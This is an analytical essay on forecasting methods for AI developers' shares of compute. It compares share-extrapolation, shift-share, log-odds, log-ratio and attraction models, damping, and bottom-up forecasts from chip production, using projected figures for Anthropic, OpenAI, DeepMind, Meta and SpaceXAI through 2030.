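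| Year | Growth of the total | Growth of OpenAI | OpenAI's share at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.32× | 4.52× | 29.7% |
| 2027 | 4.47× | 4.52× | 30.0% |
| 2028 | 4.62× | 4.52× | 29.4% |
| 2029 | 4.77× | 4.52× | 27.8% |
| 2030 | 4.91× | 4.52× | 25.6% |

OpenAI gains share as long as it grows faster than the total, which it no longer does from 2028. If the method runs for long enough, the share of every developer except the fastest-growing one falls almost to zero. The projection then depends on Anthropic's estimated growth rate, the only one that compares a spending-based estimate for 2024 with a power-based estimate for 2025.

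### Why a constant share of growth changes so little

The share-of-growth column looks almost the same as the constant-share column, although the assumptions sound quite different. The reason is that compute grew so fast in the base period. Of the 6.127 million H100e the five developers had at the end of 2025, they had added 4.661 million, or 76 percent, during that year. Anthropic's share of all the chips was therefore already mostly its share of the new ones:

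19.4% = 0.76 × 21.0% + 0.24 × 14.3%

where 14.3 percent is its share of the chips from before 2025. As the old chips become a smaller part of the total, Anthropic's share approaches 21.0 percent, and it can never go higher. Only 1.6 points separate 19.4 from 21.0. If the total triples, two-thirds of that gap closes in the first year.

In a slower market, the same method can project a much larger change in share. If the group's total had grown by only 10 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's share had still risen from 14.3 to 19.4 percent, Anthropic would have taken 71 percent of the growth. If it kept taking that portion and the total kept growing by 10 percent a year, its share would reach 39 percent in 2030. Demographers developed the method for populations that take about a decade to grow by that much, and for them it gives meaningfully different results from holding shares constant. For AI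 compute the two methods give practically the same results, so averaging all four methods gives double weight to the view that shares will change little.

Straight-line methods give nearly the same result. Rayer (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, tested a linear technique, in which a county gains the same number of people every decade. If each developer adds as many H100e every year as it did in 2025, Anthropic's share in 2030 is 20.7 percent. Rayer also tested a modified version, which subtracts the sum of the linear projections from an independent national total and divides the difference among the counties in proportion to their launch-year size. If the total triples every year, the difference is 98 percent of the five developers' compute in 2030, so the modified method gives Anthropic 19.4 percent, the same as constant-share.

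The share-of-growth method can also produce impossible shares if a developer shrank in the base period while the total grew. Suppose a developer went from 6 units to 5 while the total went from 50 to 100. Its share of growth is −1 ÷ 50, or minus 2 percent. If the total doubles again, to 200, the developer loses 2 units and has 3 left. When the total reaches 400, it loses 4 more and has minus 1. Faster industry growth makes the projected losses bigger, when one would expect the opposite. The method is also unreliable if the total hardly changed in the base period, because it involves dividing by a number close to zero.

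None of the five developers shrank in 2025, but one could easily shrink over a shorter base period. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, excluding what SpaceX rents to Anthropic. SpaceX had also agreed to rent Google another 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, starting in October. Unless SpaceX installed enough new chips to replace them, a base period from mid-2026 to late 2026 would show SpaceXAI shrinking during a boom.

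### Classical shift-share analysis

The choice between these methods depends partly on why Anthropic's share rose in 2025 and SpaceXAI's fell. The shift-share projection method extends a past change in share regardless of its cause. Despite the similar name, it is different from shift-share analysis, which regional economists use to break past growth into components and which does not produce projections by itself.

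Selting and Loveridge (1992), in *A Summary of the Literature on Shift-Share Analysis*, trace the idea to a US government economist in the 1940s who wanted to compare the growth of industries in each state with the nation's. In its standard form, the analysis divides the growth of one industry in one region into these effects:

- The national growth effect is what the industry would have added if it had grown at the same rate as the whole national economy.
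- The industry mix effect is the extra growth, or the shortfall, due to that industry growing faster or slower than the economy nationwide.
- The competitive effect is the remainder, due to the industry growing faster or slower in this region than it did nationwide.

For AI developers, chip types can take the place of industries. Let E be the amount of one chip type a company had at the start, g the growth rate of all chips in the group, g(type) the group's growth rate for that type, and g(own) the company's growth rate for that type. Then the company's growth in that type is

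E × g + E × [g(type) − g] + E × [g(own) − g(type)]

Everything cancels except E × g(own), so the three effects always add up to the actual growth. Because the formula is an identity, this doesn't show that each effect measures what its label suggests.

This example uses Epoch AI's median estimates of the chips that Google and Meta own, in thousands of H100e. The estimates cover each company's whole fleet, not only the chips its AI labs use.

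| Fleet | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Nvidia chips | 433 | 1,230 | 184% |
| Google, TPUs | 916 | 3,730 | 307% |
| Meta, Nvidia chips | 603 | 1,840 | 205% |
| Meta, AMD chips | 220 | 458 | 108% |
| Both companies, Nvidia chips | 1,036 | 3,070 | 196% |
| Both companies, all chips | 2,172 | 7,258 | 234% |

Google's fleet grew by 3.611 million H100e. Using unrounded growth rates, the calculation goes as follows.

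1. If all of Google's 1.349 million H100e had grown at the overall rate of 234 percent, it would have added 3.159 million.
2. TPUs grew faster than the overall rate, which accounts for another 669,000. Nvidia chips grew more slowly, which takes away 164,000. The net mix effect is plus 505,000.
3. Google's Nvidia chips grew by 184 percent, while the two companies' Nvidia chips together grew by 196 percent. This gives a competitive effect of minus 53,000. For TPUs the competitive effect is zero, because Google owns all the TPUs in the group.

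Overall growth adds 1.927 million to Meta's total, the mix subtracts 505,000 and the competitive effect adds 53,000. Because there are only two companies, Meta's mix and competitive effects are equal and opposite to the other company's.

Google's share of the combined fleet rose from 62 to 68 percent. The analysis attributes more than all of that gain to its mix of chips, which makes Google itself look slightly uncompetitive. But Google designs TPUs and decides how many to order, so their rapid growth was largely its own doing. According to Selting and Loveridge, Dawson pointed out a similar problem in regional analysis in 1982. When a few regions dominate an industry, their growth is most of the industry's growth, so comparing them with the industry understates their own contribution. The problem is especially bad in AI because the industry has few companies and several of its chips have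 one main owner.

The projection method avoids this difficulty because it uses only the 62 and the 68, not data on chip types. It would add another 6 points for 2026.

### The dispute over forecasting with it

Economists soon began to use the classical analysis for forecasting too. They took national forecasts for each industry from other sources and assumed that each region's competitive effect would continue. In the chip example, suppose an analyst expects the two companies' combined Nvidia chips to grow by 150 percent next year. Google's Nvidia chips grew 12 points less than the combined total in 2025, so the analyst would project 138 percent for Google. Those 12 points are the only part of the projection specific to Google, so it is better than assuming equal growth only if the competitive effect lasts.

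H. James Brown tested this in 1969, using manufacturing employment in 17 US metropolitan areas between 1947 and 1963. He compared forecasts that repeated the last period's competitive effect with forecasts that left it out and let each local industry grow at its national rate. The forecasts that left it out did better. He concluded that the competitive effect changed without any pattern and that forecasters might as well treat it as random.

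Miller (1974), in *Employment Projections Within A Shift-Share Framework*, thought this went too far. Using data for 32 sectors in 3,102 counties, he checked how well each county's competitive effect in the 1940s predicted its effect in the 1950s. The earlier effect explained only 10 percent of the variation between counties, but 64 percent between states. He reasoned that a single event, such as a plant or military base opening, can dominate a decade of growth in a small county and is unlikely to happen again, while such events mostly cancel out across a whole state.

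Miller also argued that Brown had tested only two extremes, repeating the competitive effect in full and dropping it altogether. For counties, the best prediction carried forward about a third of it. This criticism is fair and applies to the projection methods too. The constant-share method carries forward none of the past change in a share, the shift-share method carries forward all of it, and the best answer may well lie in between. But Miller's own results gave little support to the classical approach. Even with perfect knowledge of how fast each sector would grow nationally, its typical error for a county was 18.1 percentage points, compared with 18.8 for a simple extrapolation of total employment.

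Other studies found mixed evidence. Kuehn found little or no stability in 18 of 29 industries across 372 counties. Gerking and Barrington, using 25 years of data from 38 states, rejected the hypothesis of a stable competitive effect in most cases but could not reject it in over 35 percent. Kurre and Weller compared ten forecasting models for Erie County, Pennsylvania, in 1989, and shift-share models came second and third, which is encouraging but covers only one county.

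Selting and Loveridge conclude from this literature that the competitive effect is stable only in some sectors and regions, so forecasters cannot assume it is stable. They also give a theoretical reason to expect it to fade. If a place is unusually profitable for an industry, more firms will move in until the advantage is gone. A forecaster who keeps the effect constant is assuming that success leads to more success. That is at least arguable for AI developers, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, but the arithmetic provides no evidence for this assumption about the industry.

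Some forecasters still make the assumption without testing it. In *A Methodological Note for Local Demographic Projections*, Alonso González, Fernández Vázquez and Rubiera Morollón (2015) divided an official population projection for the Spanish region of Asturias among its 78 municipalities. For each age group, they chose growth rates that stayed as close as possible to each municipality's past local effect while making the municipal figures add up to the official regional ones. They justify this by saying it is easy to assume that local characteristics are stable. The method guarantees that the parts match the total, but it can still assign growth to the wrong municipalities.

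AI developers are probably more like Miller's small counties than his states, because a few large deals account for much of their compute. One Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly two-fifths of the compute Anthropic used. The shift-share method reaches 45 percent by repeating Anthropic's 2025 gain of 5.2 points five times. The Colossus 1 contract alone would have moved Anthropic's share by almost as much as that one-year gain.

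## Keeping projected shares between zero and 100 percent

The shift-share method gives SpaceXAI a share below zero in 2028. Other methods can give a developer more than the whole market. Epoch AI's naïve illustration does so if it runs for long enough: two companies hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

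which passes 80 percent during the fifth year and 100 percent after about 5.6 years. The table below starts the world at 100 units of compute.

| Year | Two companies | World | Everyone else | Growth of everyone else | Two companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | | 20.0% |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 220 | 2.75× | 26.7% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 580 | 2.64× | 35.6% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 1,420 | 2.45× | 47.4% |
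| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 2,980 | 2.10× | 63.2% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 3,820 | 1.28× | 84.3% |
| 6 | 81,920 | 72,900 | −9,020 | | 112.4% |

The projection becomes implausible before the sixth year. Everyone else's compute peaks shortly before the end of the fifth year and then shrinks, so cloud customers, smaller AI companies and scientific users would be giving up chips while the world's stock was still tripling. This decline is a result of subtracting the two companies' compute from the total, not a separate assumption.

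Now suppose that everyone else triples, instead of the world. The odds (the two companies' compute divided by everyone else's) start at 20/80 = 0.25 and rise by a factor of 4/3 every year. After five years they are

0.25 × (4/3)⁵ = 1.05

and the share is 1.05 ÷ 2.05, or 51 percent. Reaching 80 percent now takes 9.6 years, twice as long as before, and the share never reaches 100. The two companies quadruple every year in both versions. The whole difference between 84 and 51 percent comes from what they are growing faster than: a total that includes them, or everyone else.

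The second version needs more chips. The world's compute grows by a factor of 3.2 in the first year and 3.4 in the fifth, and ends at 399 times its starting level instead of 243. The projection doesn't show whether chip factories and investors could supply that much.

Neither version quite matches the data, because Epoch AI's estimate that compute tripled in 2025 is for the world's total, including the two companies' own chips. If the companies' compute quadrupled while the total tripled, and they finished the year with 20 percent, they started it with 15 percent. Everyone else's share fell from 85 to 80 percent of a total that tripled, so their compute grew by a factor of 2.82. If both groups keep growing at those rates, the odds rise by a factor of 4/2.82 = 1.42 a year and the two companies' share reaches 59 percent after five years. This seems the most faithful way to extend what Epoch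 AI measured.

Projected shares stay between zero and 100 percent if the horizon is short enough. Dean's forecast multiplies the leading company's share by 1.5 a year and ends in late 2027, when the share reaches 20 percent. Four more years at that rate would take it to 101 percent.

### Cutting off and rescaling

The crudest repair is to replace every negative share with zero and then shrink the others until they add to 100 percent:

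new sᵢ = max(sᵢ, 0) ÷ Σ max(sⱼ, 0)

The shift-share projection for 2030 gives SpaceXAI a share of minus 9.0 percent. Setting that share to zero and dividing the other four by 1.09 brings the total back to about 100 percent. This lowers Anthropic's share from 45.3 to 41.5 percent, OpenAI's from 39.0 to 35.8, Meta's from 13.0 to 11.9 and Google DeepMind's from 11.8 to 10.8.

This assumes that the other four developers lose share in proportion to their size to offset SpaceXAI's negative share. Anthropic loses nearly 4 points only because SpaceXAI's projection is faulty. The adjustment also leaves SpaceXAI with no compute from August 2028. A negative share is a useful warning that a trend can't continue. Clipping removes that warning but keeps the trend, so anyone who clips should at least disclose it.

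Demographers have the same problem. *Methods for Small Area Population Forecasts* (Wilson, Grossman and Alexander, 2022) summarises a project in which Hachadoorian, Gaffin and Engelman projected the population of small grid squares covering the world from 1995 to 2025. Both the shift-share and the share-of-growth methods produced some negative populations. The researchers used share-of-growth for most countries, and shift-share where a country's population had switched between growth and decline. After such a switch, share-of-growth assigns the largest losses to the places that had been growing fastest.

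### A straight line in log-odds

A better approach is to project something that has no limits and convert it back into a share at the end. Naert and Bultez (1972), in *Logically Consistent Market Share Models*, do this for competing brands. A share runs from 0 to 1, its odds s/(1−s) run from 0 to infinity, and the logarithm of the odds runs from minus infinity to infinity. The analyst extends a straight line in log-odds:

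L = ln[s ÷ (1 − s)]

L(target) = L(launch) + (x ÷ y) × [L(launch) − L(base)]

s(target) = e^L(target) ÷ (1 + e^L(target))

where x is the horizon and y the base period, in years. However far the line goes, the share stays between 0 and 100 percent.

Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and the other four developers had 1,257,000, so its odds (its compute divided by theirs) were 0.166. A year later its odds were 0.241, or 1.45 times as high. If they grow at that rate for five more years, they will reach 0.241 × 1.45⁵ = 1.54, which is a share of 61 percent. SpaceXAI's odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level in 2025. If that rate continues, its share will be 1.8 percent in 2030, whereas a straight-line projection of its share gives minus 9 percent.

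A straight line in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in the share. If g is the yearly change in log-odds, the share s changes by about g × s × (1 − s) a year, so it moves fastest at 50 percent and slows near 0 or 100 percent. With the 4/3 growth factor from the illustration, g is 0.29. A company with 20 percent then gains between 4 and 5 points a year, one with 50 percent gains about 7, and one with 90 percent gains less than 3.

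The method treats everyone else as a single competitor with a constant growth rate. Anthropic's four rivals together grew 3.93-fold in 2025, and the 61 percent depends on that rate continuing every year. But if each rival keeps its own growth rate, OpenAI becomes a larger part of the four and raises their combined growth rate, so the separate-growth method gives Anthropic 56 percent instead of 61.

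Projecting all five developers this way gives 2030 shares of 61 percent for Anthropic, 40 for OpenAI, 15 for DeepMind, 13 for Meta and 2 for SpaceXAI, which add up to 131 percent. Naert and Bultez noticed that marketing researchers often missed this problem because they cared about one brand and implicitly gave the remaining share to its rivals. If these researchers had estimated equations for the rivals too, the shares would often not have added up to 100 percent.

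Naert and Bultez show that if a linear equation predicts each brand's share from variables such as its own advertising, the shares are guaranteed to add to one only if advertising has the same effect for every brand. A researcher who wants a model to let some brands respond more strongly than others therefore generally needs a nonlinear one.

### Log-ratios for several developers

The statistician John Aitchison worked out a method for data that have to add up to a fixed total. Fry and Sexton (1996), in *The stochastic specification of attraction models*, apply it to the shares of competing brands. The analyst picks one member of the group as a reference and takes the logarithm of every other member's share divided by the reference's share:

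yᵢ = ln(sᵢ ÷ s_ref)

Five developers give four such log-ratios, and each can take any value. After projecting them, the analyst converts them back with

sᵢ = e^yᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ e^yⱼ) and s_ref = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ e^yⱼ)

where the sums run over the four developers other than the reference. All five shares come out positive and add to 100 percent.

With OpenAI as the reference, the calculation for 2030 looks like this:

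| Developer | Compute relative to OpenAI, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Yearly factor | Same, 2030 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.088 | 0.908 | 0.835 | 0.368 | 9.4% |
| Anthropic | 0.541 | 0.683 | 1.261 | 2.176 | 55.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.642 | 0.571 | 0.889 | 0.318 | 8.1% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.526 | 0.353 | 0.671 | 0.048 | 1.2% |

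These shares match those from the separate-growth method, and the two methods always agree. The total cancels when one share is divided by another, so sᵢ/s_ref equals developer i's compute divided by the reference developer's. If the two grow by constant annual factors Gᵢ and G_ref, the log-ratio changes by ln Gᵢ − ln G_ref every year, so it follows a straight line. The choice of reference developer does not affect the shares.

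The fastest grower therefore ends up with almost everything, as before. Anthropic's share reaches 84 percent in 2035 and passes 90 percent in 2038, because of one year's difference in growth between 2024 and 2025. (The method also needs every share to be above zero, since zero has no logarithm, so developers that do not exist yet require separate treatment.)

### Attraction models

Marketing researchers reached the same formula by asking why customers choose one brand over another. In an attraction model, each brand has a certain pull on customers, and its share is its own pull divided by the sum of all pulls:

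sᵢ = Aᵢ ÷ Σ Aⱼ

*Understanding Market Shares* (Cooper and Nakanishi, 1988) gives an example with three firms. Each firm's pull depends on a general effectiveness factor and on its price, advertising and trade allowances (payments to shops that stock the product), which have exponents of −1.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The pulls are about 69,800, 79,600 and 94,000. A firm's share is its pull divided by the total, so the first firm has 69,800 ÷ 243,500, or 28.7 percent of the market, the second has 32.7 percent and the third has 38.6 percent.

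An analyst could project shares of compute from developers' revenue in the same way. Suppose three developers earn $40 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion a year, and each one's share of compute is proportional to its revenue raised to some power b. If b is 1, the first developer has 50 percent of the compute, and doubling its revenue would raise this to 67 percent. If b is 0.5, it has 42 percent, and doubling its revenue would raise this to only 51 percent. In models of this form, a 1 percent increase in revenue raises a developer's share s by about b × (1 − s) percent, so the percentage gain shrinks as the share grows.

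This approach is appealing because the projection depends on causes, not only on past shares. But the analyst has to project every developer's revenue and estimate b, which is hard with five developers and two years of data. If the analyst instead assumes that each pull grows at a constant rate, the model is the same as the log-ratio method.

Attraction models also make the questionable assumption that when one firm gains share, each rival loses the same fraction of its own share. In Cooper and Nakanishi's example, the second firm cuts its price from $11.30 to $10.00 and its share rises from 32.7 to 37.7 percent. The first firm's share falls from 28.7 to 26.5 percent and the third's from 38.6 to 35.7 percent, so each loses about 7 percent of its previous share.

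This rule of proportional losses comes from the theory behind the formula. Bell, Keeney and Little derived it in 1975 from four assumptions:

- No brand has a negative pull, and at least one has a positive pull.
- A brand with no pull has no share.
- Brands with equal pull have equal shares.
- If a rival's pull changes by a given amount, the effect on a brand's share does not depend on which rival it was.

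Cooper (1993), in *Market-Share Models*, calls the first three uncontroversial but says the last has attracted much criticism. For example, a cheaper box of unsweetened cereal will probably take more sales from other unsweetened cereals than from sugary ones. Batsell and Polking (1985), in *A New Class of Market Share Models*, say such models have been widely criticized for ignoring that some products are closer substitutes than others.

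The objection is especially serious for compute, because one contract can move a large block of chips between two named companies. The Colossus 1 deal raises Anthropic's share of the five developers' compute by 4.6 percentage points when applied to the end-2025 figures. If the other four lost share in proportion to their size, OpenAI would lose 1.6 of those points, DeepMind 1.5, Meta 0.9 and SpaceXAI 0.6, but all 4.6 points came from SpaceXAI. Anthropic also rents chips from Google that DeepMind might otherwise have used.

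Researchers have built versions that relax the assumption. *Specification and empirical evaluation of a cluster-asymmetry market share model*, for instance, groups brands into clusters so that some rivals compete more closely than others. When projecting AI developers' shares, it is probably easier to take the known deals out of the trend and add them back by hand.

### Possible but not plausible

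All these repairs ensure that no share is negative and that the shares add up to 100 percent. These accounting limits hold whatever happens in the industry, so they carry no information about it. A projection that respects them can still be absurd. When Fry and Sexton fitted an attraction model to 119 observations of five consumer brands, the shares were all possible and the model fitted well. But it implied that a 10 percent price rise would increase one brand's share by 5 percent and another's by 9 percent. Fry and Sexton acknowledge that they didn't expect this, and note that one of these brands was a mixture of generic products and the other a mixture of small manufacturers.

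A similar problem arises if the analyst adds everyone else in the world as a sixth competitor. If the world's operating compute tripled in 2025, the compute outside the five developers grew by a factor of about 2.6. Keeping all six growth rates constant gives the five developers 77 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2028, which is possible. But the six amounts add up to about 710 million H100e, far more than the 432 million the world would have if its total compute tripled every year.

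Tests in marketing suggest that keeping projected shares between zero and 100 percent does little to improve accuracy. Cooper lists five studies that found attraction models predicted shares only marginally better than models that can break this limit. Cooper and Nakanishi reply that the studies left out the more sophisticated attraction models, and that a manager also needs a model that makes sense. Naert and Bultez themselves accept that a linear model is often close enough.

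These findings probably apply to short AI projections too. For the end of 2026, shift-share gives Anthropic 24.6 percent, log-ratios 25.6 and log-odds 25.9, and the measurement errors are much larger than those differences. For 2030, the three methods give 45, 56 and 61 percent. The limits of zero and 100 percent matter more over that longer period, but so does the assumption, common to all three methods, that the trend will continue.

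### Ceilings and floors

A substantive limit is a claim about the world, such as "the leading developers will never use more than 80 percent of all AI compute". It is easy to build into a log-odds projection. With a floor f and a ceiling c, the analyst replaces s/(1−s) with

(s − f) ÷ (c − s)

extends the logarithm of this in a straight line, and converts back. Take the two companies whose share rose from 15 to 20 percent, with no floor and a ceiling of 60 percent. The ratio rises from 15/45 = 0.33 to 20/40 = 0.5, a factor of 1.5. After five more years it is 0.5 × 1.5⁵ = 3.80, and the share is 60% × 3.80 ÷ 4.80, or 47.5 percent.

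| Ceiling | Share after one year | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.2% | 58.8% |
| 80% | 26.0% | 54.2% |
| 60% | 25.7% | 47.5% |

The ceiling lowers the projection long before the share gets near it. But after one year the three projections are within half a percentage point of each other, and nobody can measure compute shares that precisely. The analyst therefore can't tell from the early data which ceiling is right and has to get it from another source.

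In housing, land can set the maximum, because a neighbourhood has fixed boundaries and fills up. Wilson and colleagues describe a study by Baker and others, who projected the number of homes in urban neighbourhoods of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a maximum. Baker and others used data from 1990 to 2000 to project to 2007, and reported that the curve worked remarkably well.

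Other uses of chips might limit the share of AI compute that developers can hold. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's first-pass guess is that their AI labs use roughly half of it. If the other half stayed with recommendation systems, search and outside cloud customers, a sixth of the world's compute would be unavailable to the five developers, and their combined share could not exceed about 83 percent. This is not a firm limit, though. Google's cloud customers already include Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that Meta may start selling cloud capacity too. The Colossus 1 deal also freed up chips that an analyst in 2025 would have counted as reserved for xAI.

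A floor on a developer's share is harder to justify than it looks, because it assumes that the developer will grow almost as fast as the group. Owning chips today does not ensure that growth. SpaceXAI is unlikely to throw its chips away, but if the group's total triples every year, the 615,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 will be 0.04 percent of the total in 2030. To keep 5 percent, it would need about 74 million H100e, or 120 times as many.

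Forecasters can also limit growth rates instead of levels. Wilson and colleagues report that Swanson, Schlottmann and Schmidt did this for neighbourhoods in Clark County, Nevada, by setting upper and lower limits on each area's growth from 2005 to 2020. Such limits are easy to explain, but a developer that hits one is then projected to grow at exactly that rate for the rest of the period, which is unlikely to happen.

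### Trends that fade

Differences in growth rates usually shrink with time. Rayer concluded from his tests on US counties that extreme growth and decline tend to moderate. When he projected 50 years ahead by extending ten years of exponential growth, the average error was in the millions of percent, because a few counties had briefly boomed. Using 20 years of past growth cut the average error to below 10,000 percent, and using 40 years cut it to 612 percent.

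A damped trend builds this in. Let d be the change in a log-ratio during the last year of data, and φ the fraction of that change that survives from each year to the next. Then

y(target) = y(launch) + d × (φ + φ² + … + φˣ)

If φ is 1, this is the ordinary log-ratio projection. If φ is 0.5, growth differences halve every year: Anthropic's compute grew 26 percent faster than OpenAI's in 2025, and grows about 12 percent faster in 2026 and 6 percent faster in 2027. Over five years the terms in the bracket add up to 0.97, so Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's rises from 0.683 to 0.683 × 1.261^0.97 = 0.855. Doing the same for the others and converting back gives these shares for 2030:

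| Developer | Share in 2025 | No damping | 80% survives each year | Half survives each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 25.6% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 55.7% | 37.8% | 25.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 8.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 7.1% |

Halving the differences each year lowers Anthropic's projected share by 30 points and puts OpenAI back in the lead. The terms (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on) never add up to more than 1, so the total future change is at most that of one more year like 2025. Anthropic's compute levels off at 86 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic eventually overtakes OpenAI only if more than about 62 percent of the difference carries over from each year to the next.

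Damping assumes that all the developers end up growing at the same rate, after which their shares stay fixed. There is good reason to expect this for the leaders' share of the world's compute, because they will eventually run out of other people's chips to take over. That argument does not apply to the split among the five, so Anthropic could keep growing faster than OpenAI for years after the leaders' share levels off.

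Early evidence for 2026 also suggests that halving the growth difference each year may be too fast. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic would then have between 83 and 120 percent of OpenAI's power capacity, up from 74 percent at the end of 2025. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic's power grows about 13 percent faster than OpenAI's, close to the 12 percent that halving implies for compute. If the companies finish the year level, Anthropic's power grows about 35 percent faster, compared with 26 percent for compute in 2025. The comparison is rough because power capacity and H100e measure different things. If the 26 percent difference in compute growth lasts through 2026 and starts to halve only in 2027, Anthropic leads in 2030 with a 32 percent share to OpenAI's 30.

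## Building shares up from chip supply, spending and contracts

An analyst can also project shares of compute by estimating the world total from how many chips the industry can make, and each developer's amount from its money, power supply and contracts. This approach can include a contract signed last month, which no trend from 2024 and 2025 reflects. But it needs many more judgements than extending past shares does, and the developers' amounts rarely fit the world total at the first attempt.

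### From chip production to a world total

The compute forecast that Dean published with AI 2027 in April 2025 is an unusually complete example. He splits the growth of chip production into two factors:

- Chip efficiency, the computing speed per unit of chip area, rises by a factor of 1.35 a year, which is Epoch AI's historical trend.
- Chip output, the total area of AI chips made, rises by a factor of 1.65 a year.

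Multiplying them gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. The 1.65 comes from two bottlenecks, advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory. He expects capacity for each to double every year, then divides that factor of two by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon wafers are not a bottleneck at first, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. He expects wafers to become the limit after 2027 and to slow the growth of chip output from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

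| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute made (million H100e) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year-end (million H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power for all AI data centres (GW) | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is roughly the product of the first two. In 2027, for example, 2.4 × 25 million = 60 million H100e. Adding that to the 40 million already in place gives the forecast's main result, 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. In the final year, chip efficiency rises faster than the trend because Dean expects AI companies to be using AI to design specialised chips by then.

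### From the world total to owners and users

Dean next divides the chips among their owners. For 2025, he bases the split on capital spending. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending. Dean assumed that 70 percent of this, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers and that Microsoft would pay $23,000 per H100e, which gives 2.4 million H100e. He estimates that Google gets 2.2 million for $44 billion, because it designs its own chips and pays about $20,000 per H100e.

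For 2027 he relies on judgement. Meta loses share because revenue from its open models lags behind, and xAI gains because Elon Musk can raise money. The results for the end of 2027 are:

- 18 percent each for Microsoft, Google and Amazon
- 9 percent each for Meta, xAI and all other US owners
- 8 percent for China's four largest technology companies
- 6 percent for data centres that the leading AI developer builds for itself
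- 5 percent for the rest of the world

These add to 100. The users' shares then follow from who rents to whom.

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Google, frontier AI | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Meta, frontier AI | 4% | 6% |
| China, frontier AI | 2% | 12% |
| Other US users | 23% | 11% |
| Other users elsewhere | 18% | 11% |

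Dean writes that xAI uses all the compute it owns and nothing else, yet he gives it 9 percent of owned compute and 12 percent of used compute. One of these figures is probably a mistake, and adding up the shares suggests it is the 12 percent. Google, Meta and China also have compute that they don't use for frontier AI, together about 4 or 5 percent of the world's total. Adding this to the users' shares gives about 104 percent. With 9 percent for xAI, the total is about 101 percent, and the extra 1 percent could be rounding.

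A second check compares the developers that rent compute with the cloud companies that supply it. Dean forecasts that Google will use 90 percent of its chips for its own frontier AI by the end of 2027, which leaves very little for its cloud customers. Anthropic has since committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). An analyst updating the forecast would have to lower DeepMind's share or raise Google's.

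Dean also checks that the leader could afford its share. He projects that in 2027 it will spend $100 billion on compute and earn $140 billion in revenue. So OpenAI's 20 percent share depends partly on a revenue forecast.

Dean sets the shares separately from the total, so an error in his world total would change every developer's H100e but not its share. When a developer's amount comes from its own plans, an error in the world total would change its share but not its H100e.

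### One company target and three world totals

OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, Epoch AI reported in May 2026. Epoch AI reads this, for the sake of argument, as 12 GW at the end of the year. Dividing by Dean's total for the world gives

12 ÷ 62 = 19 percent

which is almost exactly the 20 percent that Dean projected for OpenAI by a different route. This looks like strong confirmation, but some of it is luck.

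OpenAI's 12 GW and Dean's 62 GW may not measure the same kind of power. OpenAI's past disclosures probably refer to IT power, while Dean's figure is for whole data centres. If cooling and other loads add 30 percent, OpenAI's 12 GW becomes 15.6 GW, or 25 percent of the total. A developer's share of compute can also differ from its share of power. In Dean's figures, the leading developer uses about 10 of the 62 GW, or 16 percent, but has up to 20 percent of the compute because its chips are newer than average.

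A bigger problem is that the target is a year newer than the total. Patel expects the industry to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026, so Patel's additions would bring the total to about 110 GW at the end of 2027.

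The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that the industry would build only about 25 GW in 2027, rather than 50 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, reply that just 40 of the campuses they track, all in an advanced stage of construction, will deliver more than 24 GW that year. This is good evidence against Gerstner's number, though they also warn that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, which would leave some of the new buildings partly empty.

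Anthropic's capacity would reportedly grow from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, discussing a report by The Information). The next table divides both companies' plans for the end of 2027 by each world total.

| World total at the end of 2027 | OpenAI (12 GW) | Anthropic (9.5 GW) | Both |
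|---|---|---|---|
| 62 GW (Dean, April 2025) | 19% | 15% | 35% |
| 85 GW (Gerstner's guess for 2027) | 14% | 11% | 25% |
| 110 GW (Patel's additions) | 11% | 9% | 20% |

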